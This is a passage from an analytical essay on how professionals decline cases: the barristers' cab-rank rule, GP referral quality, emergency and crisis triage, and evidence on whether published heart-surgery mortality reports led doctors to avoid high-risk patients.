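Flood and Hviid thought the rule redundant and, according to the Law Gazette, wanted to abolish it. They quote Disney, who wrote in 1986 that barristers evade the rule "not infrequently" and that evasion is hard to detect and harder to prove. One of Disney's examples is from 1974, when no senior barrister at first came forward to defend IRA bombers and the Bar Council, the profession's representative body, had to appeal for help.

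The reply published by the Bar Standards Board points out some errors by Flood and Hviid. Their summary said there was no evidence of enforcement, although their notes on method mentioned the Mullins case. They also wrote that India has no cab-rank rule, but it has one. After a gang rape and murder in Delhi, a local bar association urged its members not to represent the accused. The Bar Council of India made it withdraw the statement, and the men found lawyers. The reply says this strongly suggests that such a rule is needed and probably works, but acknowledges that some of the lawyers may have wanted publicity.

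The reply's better argument is about the small number of complaints. One would expect few complaints if barristers mostly obey the rule, and everyone who wrote the reply could remember taking a case because of it. But one would also expect few if barristers evade the rule successfully, since a client who soon finds another barrister has little reason to complain. The reply reasonably asks whether critics would have taken a large number of complaints as proof that the rule was working, and they would more likely have called the rule a failure.

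The reply proposes asking instead whether anyone is unable to get representation, and states that there are no such people "as far as anyone can tell". This is a rather weak test, because the reply also credits the rule with protecting clients' choice of barrister, and the test would miss a client who settles for a sixth choice after five refusals.

The cab rank rule also has gaps that let lawyers decline clients without needing an excuse. It doesn't bind solicitors, so, as Doughty Street Chambers' *Is it time to re-assess the cab rank rule?* points out, they can turn a client away before the client reaches a barrister. It also applies differently to clients who instruct a barrister directly, an arrangement that Barrister Magazine's *Direct Access* describes as increasingly central to the profession. Higgins, in *Rebooting the Cab Rank Rule as a Limited Universal Service Obligation*, finds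 so many exceptions that it is debatable whether the rule affects access to justice at all, though he still thinks its rationale is important.

Few people in the debate object to the aim of the cab-rank rule. The Legal Services Board's *Chair’s Blog* (2023) called that aim almost self-evidently right, but asked whether the rule was really a principle to promote, with less regulatory force than its defenders sometimes claim. Legal Futures reported that the Bar Council found the Board's criticism "hard to fathom". In Legal Futures' *Lady Chief Justice speaks out in support of cab-rank rule* (2024), the most senior judge in England and Wales argued that law and justice become arbitrary without the rule.

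It is unclear how many decisions the rule changes. It may well shape the habits of barristers who would never invent an excuse, but it is weak against those who would, because a client sees only one refusal and can't compare it with the cases the barrister accepted that week. Callers posing as clients could make that comparison and also record whether the barrister offered any help after refusing.

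### What makes a good referral

Medicine has better evidence on where declined cases go, especially those that general practitioners (GPs) send to hospital. Foot, Naylor and Imison (2010), in *The quality of GP diagnosis and referral*, reviewed more than 350 articles for the King's Fund, an English health charity. About one GP consultation in 20 led to a referral. They judged referrals by three criteria:

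- necessity, meaning that patients are referred when they need it and without avoidable delay;
- destination, meaning that they go to the most appropriate place first time;
- process, which covers the letter, the tests beforehand, the patient's part in the decision, and a shared understanding of what the referral is for.

A rheumatologist told the King's Fund about a referral that failed on nearly all of these points. A GP wrote asking the clinic to see a patient with shoulder pain. The GP mentioned nothing else, so the patient went to the back of the queue and waited about six months. At the clinic she took off her shirt to show a lump on her shoulder blade the size of an ostrich egg, which turned out to be tuberculosis. The GP had evidently not examined her. She did need a specialist, so a simple count of justified referrals would have included hers.

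Misunderstandings about the purpose of a referral were common. In a 1986 study that Foot and colleagues cite, the GP, patient and consultant did not agree on the purpose in about two-thirds of cases. In a later study of heart referrals, 79% of letters gave no indication of what the GP expected. Some referrals also went to the wrong specialty, and one study found that 27% of referrals to orthopaedic surgeons would have suited a rheumatologist better.

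Necessity is the hardest criterion to judge, because doctors disagree about it. Among referrals for muscle and joint problems that the GPs themselves rated as probably or definitely unnecessary, consultants rated 43% as definitely appropriate.

GPs may send the same letter to the same clinic for different reasons. Research on referrals to physiotherapists distinguished those made wholly for the patient's benefit from "load-sharing", in which the GP spreads responsibility as part of a plan that may do the patient some good. It reserved "dumping" for referrals meant mainly to relieve pressure on the GP, with little hope of helping the patient.

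### Why a referral rate can't show quality

Health managers have often used the number of referrals as a quick way to judge general practitioners' referral decisions. Fertig, Roland and colleagues, in *Understanding variation in rates of referral among general practitioners*, tested whether unnecessary referrals explain why some practices refer many more patients than others. Among 31 practices around Cambridge in 1991–92, annual rates ranged from 84 to 208 per 1,000 patients, a 2.5-fold difference.

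Hospital consultants judged 9.6% of a sample of GP referrals possibly or definitely inappropriate, and the figure was 15.9% when measured against local guidelines. Fertig and colleagues then made the assumption most favourable to the managers' theory, that 15% of all referrals were unnecessary and all of these came from the quarter of practices with the highest rates. Removing them would have lowered the top rate to 174 per 1,000, still 2.1 times the lowest.

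GPs also applied the guidelines to patients in their surgeries. Of 194 patients with a relevant condition who were not already under a hospital, the GPs had referred 22. Had they followed the guidelines strictly, they would not have referred two of these but would have referred six others, making 26 in total. The increase was small enough to be due to chance, but it shows that a low referral rate can conceal patients who should have gone to hospital and didn't.

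Some of the variation comes from how doctors handle doubt. In *Examining the variation in GPs’ referral practice*, the GPs with the highest referral rates said they made 32.7% of their referrals to avoid overlooking something, compared with 11.9% for those with the lowest. The high referrers seem to have a stricter acceptance threshold, as the previous section uses the term. Whether it is too strict depends on what they would otherwise have missed, which the referral rate doesn't measure.

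Expertise can raise or lower a GP's referral rate. A GP who can treat more may refer less. But the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Quality patient referrals* points out that a GP with a special interest in a condition attracts patients who have it, including complicated cases, and is better at spotting rare diseases that need a specialist. The college wants low rates examined as closely as high ones.

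Foot and colleagues call the referral rate a "tin opener" that prompts a closer look, rather than a "dial" that measures performance. If a practice has many patients with heart disease but sends hardly anyone for bypass surgery, somebody should find out why. In Torfaen in Wales, GPs met weekly to review their referrals and regularly heard from consultants. After a year, hospital referrals had fallen by 30%. The fall alone would not have shown that the change was good, but patients were going to community services instead and the referral letters had improved.

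### Which referrals could more skill have avoided?

A close review of referrals can be quite simple. Elwyn and Stott (1994), in *Avoidable referrals?*, went through the 170 consecutive referrals that Elwyn had made in six months as the only doctor in an inner-city practice of 1,800 patients. For each one, they asked whether Elwyn could have managed the problem himself and, if so, what he had lacked. Stott, a GP who worked in the same area, was to be as questioning as possible.

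Elwyn and Stott excluded two referrals for lack of information. They agreed independently on 124 of the other 168 and settled the remaining 44 by discussion. Elwyn gave way in 32 and Stott in 12, after hearing more about the circumstances. They judged 110 referrals appropriate and 58 avoidable.

| What would have avoided the referral | Referrals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Other resources | 32 | A community psychiatric nurse, or results the hospital hadn't passed on |
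| A different attitude | 12 | Reassuring the parents of a child whose blocked tear duct then cleared by itself |
| More knowledge | 7 | Following a recognised treatment plan |
| More skill | 7 | Freezing warts, or cleaning an ear canal |

More skill or knowledge would have avoided only 14 referrals, about 8% of the total. A lack of resources accounts for 32 of the avoidable ones, or 55% (the article prints 72%, which doesn't match its own count). Elwyn and Stott concede that 22 of those 32 were avoidable only in theory, since a doctor can't use a nurse whom the area doesn't employ. Sending these patients to hospital was right at the time.

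Lack of competence is a sound reason to decline a case, but a weaker reason to keep declining the same kind of case for years. A GP who has never cleaned an ear canal should not practise on a patient unsupervised, but one who has sent several patients to hospital for it might reasonably take a course.

The proportions come from one doctor's practice and depend on hindsight. Elwyn and Stott knew how each case had turned out, which they admit made them more likely to call referrals avoidable. Referring a lump that proved harmless looks unnecessary afterwards, though the GP could not have known that at the time. They also examined only the patients Elwyn had referred, so the count leaves out any he should have referred but didn't.

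## Turning cases away when capacity is short

A GP whose practice is short of staff can send patients to hospital. When the hospital is short of capacity too, its staff must decide who is treated first and, at worst, who is not treated at all. Ranking cases in this way is called triage.

### How triage works

In an ordinary emergency department, a nurse asks each new arrival about the problem, checks breathing, pulse, blood pressure and alertness, and assigns a level of urgency. Canadian hospitals use five levels. The sickest patients go first, and the nurse rechecks the others while they wait, because a mild stomach ache at noon may be a burst appendix by three. Everyone who stays is eventually treated, so the urgency level only affects how soon.

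*National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) sets out how American ambulance crews should decide where to take an injured person. Crews look for certain injuries, such as bleeding that needs a tourniquet, and for danger signs, such as being unable to follow commands or having a heart rate higher than the systolic blood pressure. Any of these makes the patient high-risk, and the crew should normally take them to a major trauma centre, a hospital equipped for the worst injuries. A moderate-risk category covers how the injury happened (a fall of more than ten feet, for example) and the crew's own judgement.

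The guideline isn't meant for disasters with many casualties. For those, many American rescuers use a method called START, which takes about a minute per person:

1. Tell everyone who can walk to move aside, and tag them as minor.
2. If someone isn't breathing, open the airway. If breathing returns, tag the person for immediate treatment. If it doesn't, tag them as dead or beyond help and move on.
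3. Tag for immediate treatment anyone who is breathing more than 30 times a minute, has no pulse at the wrist or can't follow a simple command.
4. Tag everyone else as able to wait.

On an ordinary day, an ambulance crew would try to resuscitate many of the people whom a rescuer leaves at step 2.

Intensive care units may also pass over the sickest patients in an emergency. American states and hospitals have "crisis standards of care", which are rules for emergencies that overwhelm them. According to *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, when intensive care is full, all of these standards favour the patients most likely to survive over those who arrived first. Patients with lower SOFA scores get higher priority. The score adds up signs of organ failure from blood pressure, blood oxygen, three blood tests and level of consciousness.

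Under New York's guideline, doctors reassess patients on ventilators after 48 hours and may reallocate their ventilators. *Simulation of New York City’s Ventilator Allocation Guideline* applied the rules to patients from spring 2020 and found that 72.8% would have had their ventilator reallocated at that point.

### Three patients and one bed

Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and three patients who might use it.

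| Patient | Chance of survival without the bed | Chance of survival with it | Gain | Expected survivors among the three if this patient gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 15% | 10 points | 1.33 |
| Ben | 30% | 75% | 45 points | 1.68 |
| Cora | 88% | 95% | 7 points | 1.30 |

If the unit ranks patients by severity, it gives the bed to Ada. If it ranks them by chance of survival in the bed, it chooses Cora. If it ranks them by benefit, meaning how much better treatment is than the best alternative, it chooses Ben and saves the most lives.

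Only the ranking by survival resembles cream-skimming. With the bed, Cora has a 5% risk of death, Ben 25% and Ada 85%, so a manager who cared only about the unit's death rate would pick Cora, as this ranking does, although she gains least from the bed.

Crisis standards also rank patients by their chance of survival, but this needn't be cream-skimming. If everyone on the list would die without a ventilator, each patient's chance of survival with one is also the gain from it, so ranking by survival and ranking by gain give the same order. Cora wouldn't be on such a list. But if some of the patients could manage without a ventilator, ranking by survival favours the people who need it least.

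Length of stay can also change the answer. If Ben would need the bed for 15 days and Cora for two, the unit could treat seven patients like Cora in the time it takes to treat Ben. Treating them would save 0.49 expected lives, slightly more than the 0.45 from treating Ben. Taking easy cases can therefore be right when enough of them are waiting and each is quick.

### Undertriage and overtriage

Researchers measure mistakes in field triage with two rates. Undertriage is the percentage of seriously injured patients whom crews take to hospitals that are not trauma centres. Overtriage is the percentage of patients with minor or moderate injuries whom crews take to trauma centres. Newgard and colleagues explain that trauma systems accept more overtriage because undertriage leads to deaths. In one study they cite, seriously injured adults had 20% lower hospital mortality in top-level trauma centres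 than in hospitals without a trauma centre.

| | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| American target | 5% or less | 35% or less |
| Range in a systematic review | 14–34% | 12–31% |
| Ontario, 2009–2020 | 63.5% | 12.3% |

The Ontario figures come from *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026), a study of 281,268 injured adults. The Dutch limit for undertriage is 10%, twice the American one. According to *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei*, no trauma system that includes all of a region's hospitals meets either limit while keeping overtriage acceptable.

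Overtriage rates can be misleading to compare because researchers divide by different totals. In Ontario, 28,494 people with minor injuries went straight to a trauma centre, which was 12.3% of everyone with minor injuries but 52.9% of the patients who arrived there directly. *Trauma team activation for pediatric patients in Denmark* divides by the number of patients for whom a hospital called out its trauma team, and treats 25–50% as acceptable. Against that range, Ontario appears to send very few patients with minor injuries to trauma centres if the 12.3% figure is used, and slightly too many if the 52.9% figure is used.

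Crews also don't have the diagnoses that doctors made later in hospital, which Tillmann and colleagues used to classify injuries. About half of the patients were 65 or older, and more than two-thirds had fallen. A frail man who has slipped in his kitchen may have a serious head injury without looking like a trauma case. Newgard and colleagues report that undertriage is highest among older adults.

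When Ontario introduced new written triage criteria in 2015, undertriage immediately fell by 15.2% relative to its previous level, but it then rose by 2.4% a year. At that pace, most of the improvement would be gone within five years. Tillmann and colleagues conclude that triage needs continued monitoring after new rules come in.

Undertriage alone is poor evidence of cream-skimming, since it can result from the decisions of ambulance crews, who have no surgical death rate to protect. It can also mean that a hospital accepted a case it should have declined. The American College of Surgeons' *Half of Critically Injured Patients First Seen at Level III or Non-Trauma* (2025) describes 146,816 visits by severely injured adults to lower-level hospitals in 2019. In 58% of them, the hospital admitted the patient instead of transferring them to a higher-level trauma centre. The odds of this were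 68% higher for patients aged 80 or over, 76% higher for those on Medicare and 44% higher for those on Medicaid.

The link with public insurance looks suspicious, but the data can't show who was responsible. The small hospital may never have asked for a transfer, or the larger one may have refused. Some elderly patients may have preferred to stay near home. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to decide on transfers solely by the patient's needs, regardless of who pays. To check whether centres comply, an investigator would need a record of the transfers hospitals requested as well as those that took place.

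### Declining patients with poor prospects

A doctor may refuse a futile treatment, one that can't work, even when the hospital has empty beds. Low priority depends on who else is waiting, so it stops being a reason to decline when another bed opens.

A draft COVID-19 protocol in Ontario in 2020 shows how easily people confuse the two. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* reports that the protocol excluded patients with a predicted mortality above 80%. These included people with severe cognitive impairment, advanced neurodegenerative disease or high frailty scores, and people unable to carry out everyday activities. But if a patient has an 81% risk of death with intensive care and would certainly die without it, treatment raises their chance of survival by 19 percentage points, more than Ada's and Cora's gains combined. Ben should still come first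 if there is one bed, but the exclusion would keep this patient out even if the only competitor were Cora.

The principles for deciding who comes first can conflict. Most published crisis standards aim to save as many lives as possible, but another possible aim is to save as many years of life as possible. Suppose a 70-year-old has a 60% chance of survival with treatment and would live 15 more years if she survived, while a 30-year-old has a 50% chance and would live 50 more. Both would die without treatment. Treating the older patient saves more lives on average, 0.6 against 0.5, but treating the younger one saves more expected years, 25 against 9. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* reports that the life-years goal has been widely rejected. Early in the pandemic, some countries restricted care for the very old but revised these policies after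 domestic criticism.

The "fair innings" approach gives weight to the stages of life a person has yet to experience. First come, first served avoids judging anyone's prospects, but *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* points out that this rule favours people who can easily reach a hospital.

Disability-rights advocates object to survival-based rules for several reasons. In an open letter, critics of the Ontario draft argued that it implicitly gave lower priority to people with cognitive or neurodegenerative disabilities. A diagnosis may be a poor predictor of whether someone will survive pneumonia. Scores can also mislead. SOFA includes a coma scale that takes points off for not speaking normally, so someone who has never spoken may look sicker than they are. Even an accurate prediction may reflect earlier disadvantage. People from marginalised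 groups more often have chronic illnesses, and a protocol that counts those illnesses against them disadvantages them again.

Defenders of scores reply that doctors will have to choose somehow. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* lists the advantages of an objective score: it is consistent and transparent, can make doctors accountable for their choices, and may spare them some guilt. The guideline also didn't appear to worsen disparities by age, race or ethnicity in the simulation, but the paper urges caution about this result because most of the patients were white or non-Hispanic. The paper doesn't address disability, the subject of the open letter.

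Triage scoring is less objective than it sounds. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same critically ill patients. The lowest priority group included 4.3% of admissions under one guideline and 8.9% under the other, and the two groups were made up of substantially different people. A doctor who followed either guideline would be consistent, but a patient's chance of getting a ventilator could still depend on which one the hospital had adopted. There is a good case for ranking patients by their chance of survival when the prediction is accurate for the individual patient, but a much weaker one for excluding patients because their disability is on a list.

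People who are turned away still have a claim to care. *Process of Development of a County-wide Crisis Care Plan*, from Riverside County, California, holds that doctors can still do right by patients they can't save by providing palliative care and not abandoning them, but only if the process is transparent.

### Planted calls to a New Zealand helpline

Written criteria should at least make it possible to check refusals. Moriarty, McLeod and Dowell (2003), in *Mystery shopping in health service evaluation*, tried such a check on a pilot telephone service in New Zealand. Nurses worked through a fixed series of yes-or-no questions on a computer, which recommended self-care or a referral, but the nurses could override the recommendation.

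Senior academic GPs, who did not know the computer's questions, wrote four scripts, each describing a patient who needed a doctor's assessment. Six experienced market-research interviewers played the patients and made 101 calls in October and November 2001. The service knew such calls were coming, but the callers changed their names, locations and other details to seem like different people. They were to reveal certain facts only if the nurse asked. The researchers compared the callers' notes with the service's records for the 85 calls whose records they could obtain, which 24 nurses had handled.

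| Script | Fact to reveal only if asked | Calls referred to a doctor or other provider |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a sore throat | Past rheumatic fever | 8 of 19 |
| Woman with chest pain | Recent travel and use of the contraceptive pill | 12 of 16 |
| Carer of a sick child | Changed behaviour and loss of appetite | 3 of 30 |
| Young woman with painful urination | Sexual risk-taking | 20 of 20 |

That makes 43 referrals and 42 callers advised to look after themselves. (The article's text gives 43 self-care recommendations, which doesn't match its table.) Depending on how the 16 calls with missing records ended, the service referred between 43% and 58% of all callers.

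The chest-pain script initially led to too many referrals. All six callers who used it got one, and some had to avoid being sent an ambulance while staying in character. After the researchers changed the kind of pain and its location, nurses referred six of the next ten callers.

The child's illness was the same in every call, but the symptom the caller mentioned first varied. Nurses referred the child in three of the 10 calls that began with fever, and in none of the 20 that began with a rash or with vomiting and loose stools. If the first symptom made no difference, the chance that all three referrals would fall in the fever group would be about 3%.

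Many mistakes came from how nurses entered information. In two of the sore-throat calls, the nurse typed the history of rheumatic fever into the comments but answered "no" to the computer's question about it. Earlier answers scrolled off the screen, so contradictions were easy to miss. Nurses overrode the computer in only two of the 85 calls.

The company running the service objected that actors can't convey a real parent's fear and might have strayed from the script. There were no recordings to settle this. Moriarty and colleagues answered that the key facts did appear in the records, though often in the wrong place. A bigger limitation is that every script required a referral, so a service that sent every caller to a doctor would have had a perfect result. The study therefore can't detect overtriage, only undertriage. The 20 correct referrals for painful urination might reflect good judgement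 or a rule of referring everyone with that symptom.

The service aimed partly to reduce unnecessary demand on other health services, so it had a reason to prefer self-care. But the data-entry errors explain many of the failures without that motive. Callers were generally satisfied and very complimentary about the nurses, but they had no way of knowing that a "no" entered in the wrong box had determined their advice.

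### Salisbury's list of refusals

Salisbury District Hospital in England had a more ordinary shortage. Rising rates of skin cancer were bringing plastic surgery clinics more urgent referrals, so patients with harmless-looking lesions waited longer than the hospital's contracts allowed (O'Boyle and Cole, 2001, *Rationing in the NHS*). By March 1999, 666 people had been waiting over a year for minor plastic surgery. The hospital announced which conditions it would no longer treat, and O'Boyle and Cole followed the rejected referrals to audit what happened to them and how well the criteria were accepted.

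Which patients a hospital turns away can show whether it is cream-skimming. Removing a harmless lump is among the safest operations, so a hospital protecting its results would want to keep those patients. Salisbury turned them away to make room for people who might have cancer, which is the opposite of cream-skimming.

A lump that sounds harmless in a GP's letter may turn out to be malignant. Following up the rejected patients is the right way to check for this, and a published list makes it much easier because each refusal leaves a referral with a stated reason, whereas a barrister who claims to be busy leaves no such record.

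A list can also allow for doubt. South Tees NHS publishes a list of excluded and allowable skin conditions for plastic surgery, and doubt about the diagnosis is a ground for accepting a case. The entries for sebaceous cysts under both headings read "To be debated".

A published criterion can still have a bad reason behind it. *Rationing elective surgery for smokers and obese patients* describes a policy in Rotherham under which patients with a body mass index above 35 had to spend six months trying to improve their health before referral for major joint surgery, with exceptions for severe loss of function. This is a judgement about prognosis if the purpose is to make surgery safer, but if the purpose is to penalise people for their weight, it conflicts with the General Medical Council's rule against refusing or delaying treatment because patients caused their own illness. In *Health optimisation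 for patients with obesity before elective orthopaedic surgery*, professionals in England described short-term financial pressure as the main reason for such limits, and one clinician spoke of using cut-offs to "pick the winners".

*Rationing for medicines by health care providers in Indonesia* applies a common test of fair rationing to hospital drugs. The test has four conditions: relevant reasons, publicity, a way to appeal, and enforcement. The New Zealand service's questions were medically relevant, but its callers couldn't appeal against an answer they had never seen. Salisbury's announcement met the publicity condition.

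When an American trauma centre turns ambulances away, for instance because it has no beds or its scanner has failed, it must log why and for how long. Its operations committee must review every instance, and the American College of Surgeons caps the total time at 400 hours per reporting period.

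## What report cards did to the selection of heart patients

New York has kept detailed records of every heart bypass operation in the state since the late 1980s, but the records leave out patients surgeons refused. When the state began publishing death rates from these records, critics warned that surgeons would protect their figures by turning away the sickest people. Researchers have been testing that claim for more than thirty years, making this the most studied human case of a score changing who gets treated.

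### How the reports work

In a bypass operation, a surgeon grafts a blood vessel around a blocked artery of the heart. New York's health commissioner in the late 1980s, David Axelrod, was worried about high death rates after bypasses at some of the state's hospitals. Officials built a register that allowed for risk adjustment. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, describe how it worked in the 1990s:

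1. The hospital records who operated, whether the patient died in hospital, and which of about 40 conditions the patient had, such as diabetes or kidney failure.
2. A statistical model uses these conditions to predict each patient's chance of dying, which gives the expected rate for risk adjustment.
3. Every 12 to 18 months, the state publishes the results and flags hospitals that are significantly better or worse than average.

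The results come out late. Those for 1999 appeared in September 2002.

New York first published hospital results in December 1990, and results for named surgeons soon followed. Pennsylvania began in 1992 and Massachusetts in 2003. New York also reports on angioplasty, or percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into a blocked artery to open it.

### Why risk adjustment may not reassure doctors

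Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, give three reasons why doctors might refuse sick patients despite risk adjustment.

One problem is that the records are incomplete. The register may show that a patient has diabetes but not how bad it is, so a surgeon can choose the milder cases.

The gap between good and poor surgeons may also be widest among very sick patients. If so, a poor surgeon who operates only on healthy ones will be hard to distinguish from a good surgeon.

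The third reason is luck. Suppose a surgeon accepts ten patients who each have a 20% risk of death, and the model predicts that risk correctly. The surgeon should expect two deaths, but has a 12% chance of four or more. Good luck would improve the surgeon's rating, but bad luck could end a career, so a cautious surgeon may decline such patients. The problem is worse for surgeons who treat few patients.

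Cardiologists have even more reason to worry, because their patients' risk of death varies so much. *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting* (Zimmet, 2016) reports that about 0.6% of patients die after a planned angioplasty, compared with more than 40% of those in cardiogenic shock, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood. One shock patient therefore adds as many expected deaths as about 67 patients having planned angioplasties. The American College of Cardiology's *Should PCI Outcomes Be Publically Reported?* (2016) notes that deaths among the most critical patients mostly reflect factors unrelated to the procedure, so they may be a poor guide to the cardiologist's competence.

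### Four possible effects

The Boston surgeon Ernest Codman campaigned for surgeons to publish their results, but in 1913 he feared that those preoccupied with mortality would avoid desperate operations worth attempting. He thought a 50% death rate was acceptable for removing a cancerous stomach, since the cancer would otherwise kill the patient. He added that few surgeons in private practice had a reputation that could survive such a rate.

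Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, set out four things that may happen when doctors become wary of risk:

- Some high-risk patients don't get a treatment that would have helped them.
- Innovation slows down, because new techniques are often riskier at first and doctors won't try them even on fully informed patients who want them.
- Some patients are spared a hopeless operation.
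- Less capable surgeons pass difficult patients on to better ones.

### Conflicting evidence on bypass surgery

In a survey by Schneider and Epstein in Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on high-risk patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for these patients. Burack and colleagues found that New York surgeons were more likely to refuse high-risk bypass patients than equally risky patients with a torn aorta, whose results the state didn't publish.

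Records of actual operations are less clear. Omoigui and colleagues found that the number of New Yorkers going to the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio for a bypass rose from about 61 a year in 1980–88 to 96 a year in 1989–93. These patients had a higher predicted risk of death than patients from anywhere else. New York's surgeons seemed to be sending their hardest cases out of state.

Chassin and colleagues, who included officials behind the reports, replied that the first report came out in December 1990, so it could hardly have affected referrals before 1991. The 482 patients in the study made up only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had a bypass in those years. Within New York, the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk above 7.5% rose 73%, from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992, while the number of low-risk patients rose 11%. Peterson and colleagues found that the share of older New Yorkers leaving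 the state for a bypass fell over the same period.

The reply refutes the idea that patients left for Ohio in large numbers. Its figures on high-risk patients are less conclusive, because a hospital that records more risk factors raises its predicted death rate and so improves its score. Some of the 73% may reflect better record-keeping or exaggeration. Hannan and colleagues also found that the number of New York bypass patients aged 80 or over grew by 65% between 1994 and 1999, and age is much harder to exaggerate. But surgeons can operate on more very old patients and still refuse many who would benefit.

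Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records of older patients to compare trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994. They measured illness by how much hospital care a patient had needed in the previous year. After the reports began, bypass patients in the two states were 2.4% to 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere would predict. Heart-attack patients showed no such change, so the difference was not due to better health among older people with heart disease in these states. Surgeons performed more bypasses on heart-attack patients overall, but all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before.

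Critics reasonably objected to the measure of illness. About 70% of heart-attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, so the measure can't distinguish a fit 66-year-old from a frail 85-year-old who had stayed out of hospital. The differences in treatment also disappeared when Dranove and colleagues allowed each of the two states its own long-term trend, but the differences in patients' later health remained.

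Cutler and colleagues compared hospitals within New York and found that in the year after the state flagged a hospital for high mortality, it lost about five bypass patients a month, a tenth of the average hospital's total. The whole loss was among lower-risk patients, which suggests that these patients or their cardiologists chose other hospitals. If the hospital's surgeons had been avoiding risk, the sickest patients should have disappeared first. But this comparison would miss it if surgeons at every hospital became more cautious at once.

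Werner and colleagues found selection by race and ethnicity. After the reports began, the gap in bypass rates between white and black patients in New York grew by 2 percentage points relative to other states, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients grew by 3.4 points.

Shahian and colleagues find no compelling evidence of risk aversion in the heart surgery records, but add that aggregate figures may not reflect decisions about individual patients. That seems right. Surgeons probably did refuse some patients because of the reports, since so many said they had, but there were too few refusals, or too many other changes at the time, for statewide totals to show them clearly.

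### Did sicker patients reach better surgeons?

Glance and colleagues examined bypass operations in New York from 1997 to 1999 and found that riskier patients tended to have better surgeons. They rated surgeons by the ratio of actual to expected deaths, so a lower ratio is better. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a patient's risk, the surgeon's ratio was lower by 0.034. If patients with a 10% risk typically had surgeons with a ratio of 1.00, patients with a 30% risk would typically have surgeons with a ratio of about 0.93.

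The difference is modest and may not be due to the reports. All the operations took place years after publication began, so the study has no earlier period for comparison. The pattern could also appear if the state's model overestimated the danger to very sick patients, because any surgeon who operated on them would then look good.

Dranove and colleagues compared patients before and after the reports began in New York and Pennsylvania. Afterward, each hospital's heart-attack patients were more alike in how ill they were, and the sicker ones increasingly went to teaching hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals stayed about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals were healthier than before. Good referral would produce this pattern if teaching hospitals are better at difficult cases, which Dranove and colleagues assume because they couldn't measure quality directly.

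In California, Romano and colleagues found that after the state identified certain hospitals as having high mortality, those hospitals operated on healthier patients, whose expected death rate was about 25% lower. The hospitals may have been avoiding sick patients, or doctors may have been sending those patients to better hospitals.

Cardiologists probably weren't using the reports to match patients with surgeons. In a 2011 survey in New York, 94% of cardiologists knew about the reports, but only 25% said the reports had a moderate or substantial effect on referrals. Any matching may have occurred more because weaker surgeons declined difficult cases.

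### Heart attacks and angioplasty

The evidence of avoidance is stronger for angioplasty. Moscucci and colleagues compared angioplasty patients from 1998–2000 in New York with those in Michigan, which had no public reports. Patients in shock made up 0.38% of the New York group and 2.56% of the Michigan group. New York used a stricter definition of shock, which could explain part of this gap. But heart-attack patients also made up a smaller share of the New York group, 8.7% compared with 14.4% in Michigan.

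Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012), in *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes*, studied everyone on Medicare who had a heart attack, whether or not they had angioplasty. In 2010, 37.7% of these patients had the procedure in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which had public reporting, compared with 42.7% in seven nearby states that did not. Massachusetts began reporting later than the other two, so its rates can be compared before and after. Its angioplasty rate had been 40.6%, close to the 41.8% in the non-reporting states. Afterwards, the rate in those states rose to 45.6%, while the rate in Massachusetts barely changed. The reports may therefore have kept Massachusetts from expanding angioplasty as fast as its neighbours, without reducing its use.

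Massachusetts also labelled four busy hospitals as having unusually high death rates. McCabe and colleagues found that the predicted risk of death among these hospitals' angioplasty patients then fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. The fall was clear only among patients who had neither shock nor the most serious kind of heart attack, perhaps because doctors have more freedom to decide about less urgent cases.

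Narins and colleagues surveyed every cardiologist named in New York's angioplasty reports for 1998–2000. Of those who replied, 79% said the reports influenced whether they offered angioplasty to high-risk patients, and 83% thought that some patients who might benefit would not get it. 85% believed that risk adjustment didn't protect them enough, and 88% believed that colleagues were exaggerating risk factors. Few doctors would falsely admit that their own scores affect whom they treat, even if they dislike being graded and so have a reason to blame the reports.

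In *Association between public reporting of outcomes with procedural management and mortality*, Waldo, McCabe and colleagues (2015) examined 84,121 heart-attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and six states without public reporting. Their results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference.

| Reporting states compared with the others | Odds ratio |
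|---|---|
| Receiving angioplasty | 0.81 |
| Receiving angioplasty, among patients with shock or cardiac arrest | 0.58 |
| Dying in hospital, all heart-attack patients | 1.21 |
| Dying in hospital, patients who had angioplasty | 0.71 |
| Dying in hospital, patients who did not | 1.30 |

If 10% of all heart-attack patients died in the other states, an odds ratio of 1.21 would mean that about 12% died in New York and Massachusetts. The extra deaths were among patients who didn't have angioplasty, as one would expect if doctors were withholding it from people it could have saved.

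Joynt and colleagues, however, found no difference in overall mortality. They studied only older patients and included Pennsylvania, which may account for the disagreement. States also differ in many ways besides reporting. Singh, Mendirichaga and colleagues found in *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) that shock patients in New York and Massachusetts were less likely to get a pump or other machine to support the heart. The gap was larger among patients who hadn't had a heart attack. Reports on angioplasty should matter less for these patients, so some of the caution in these two states probably has another cause.

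### The patients missing from the records

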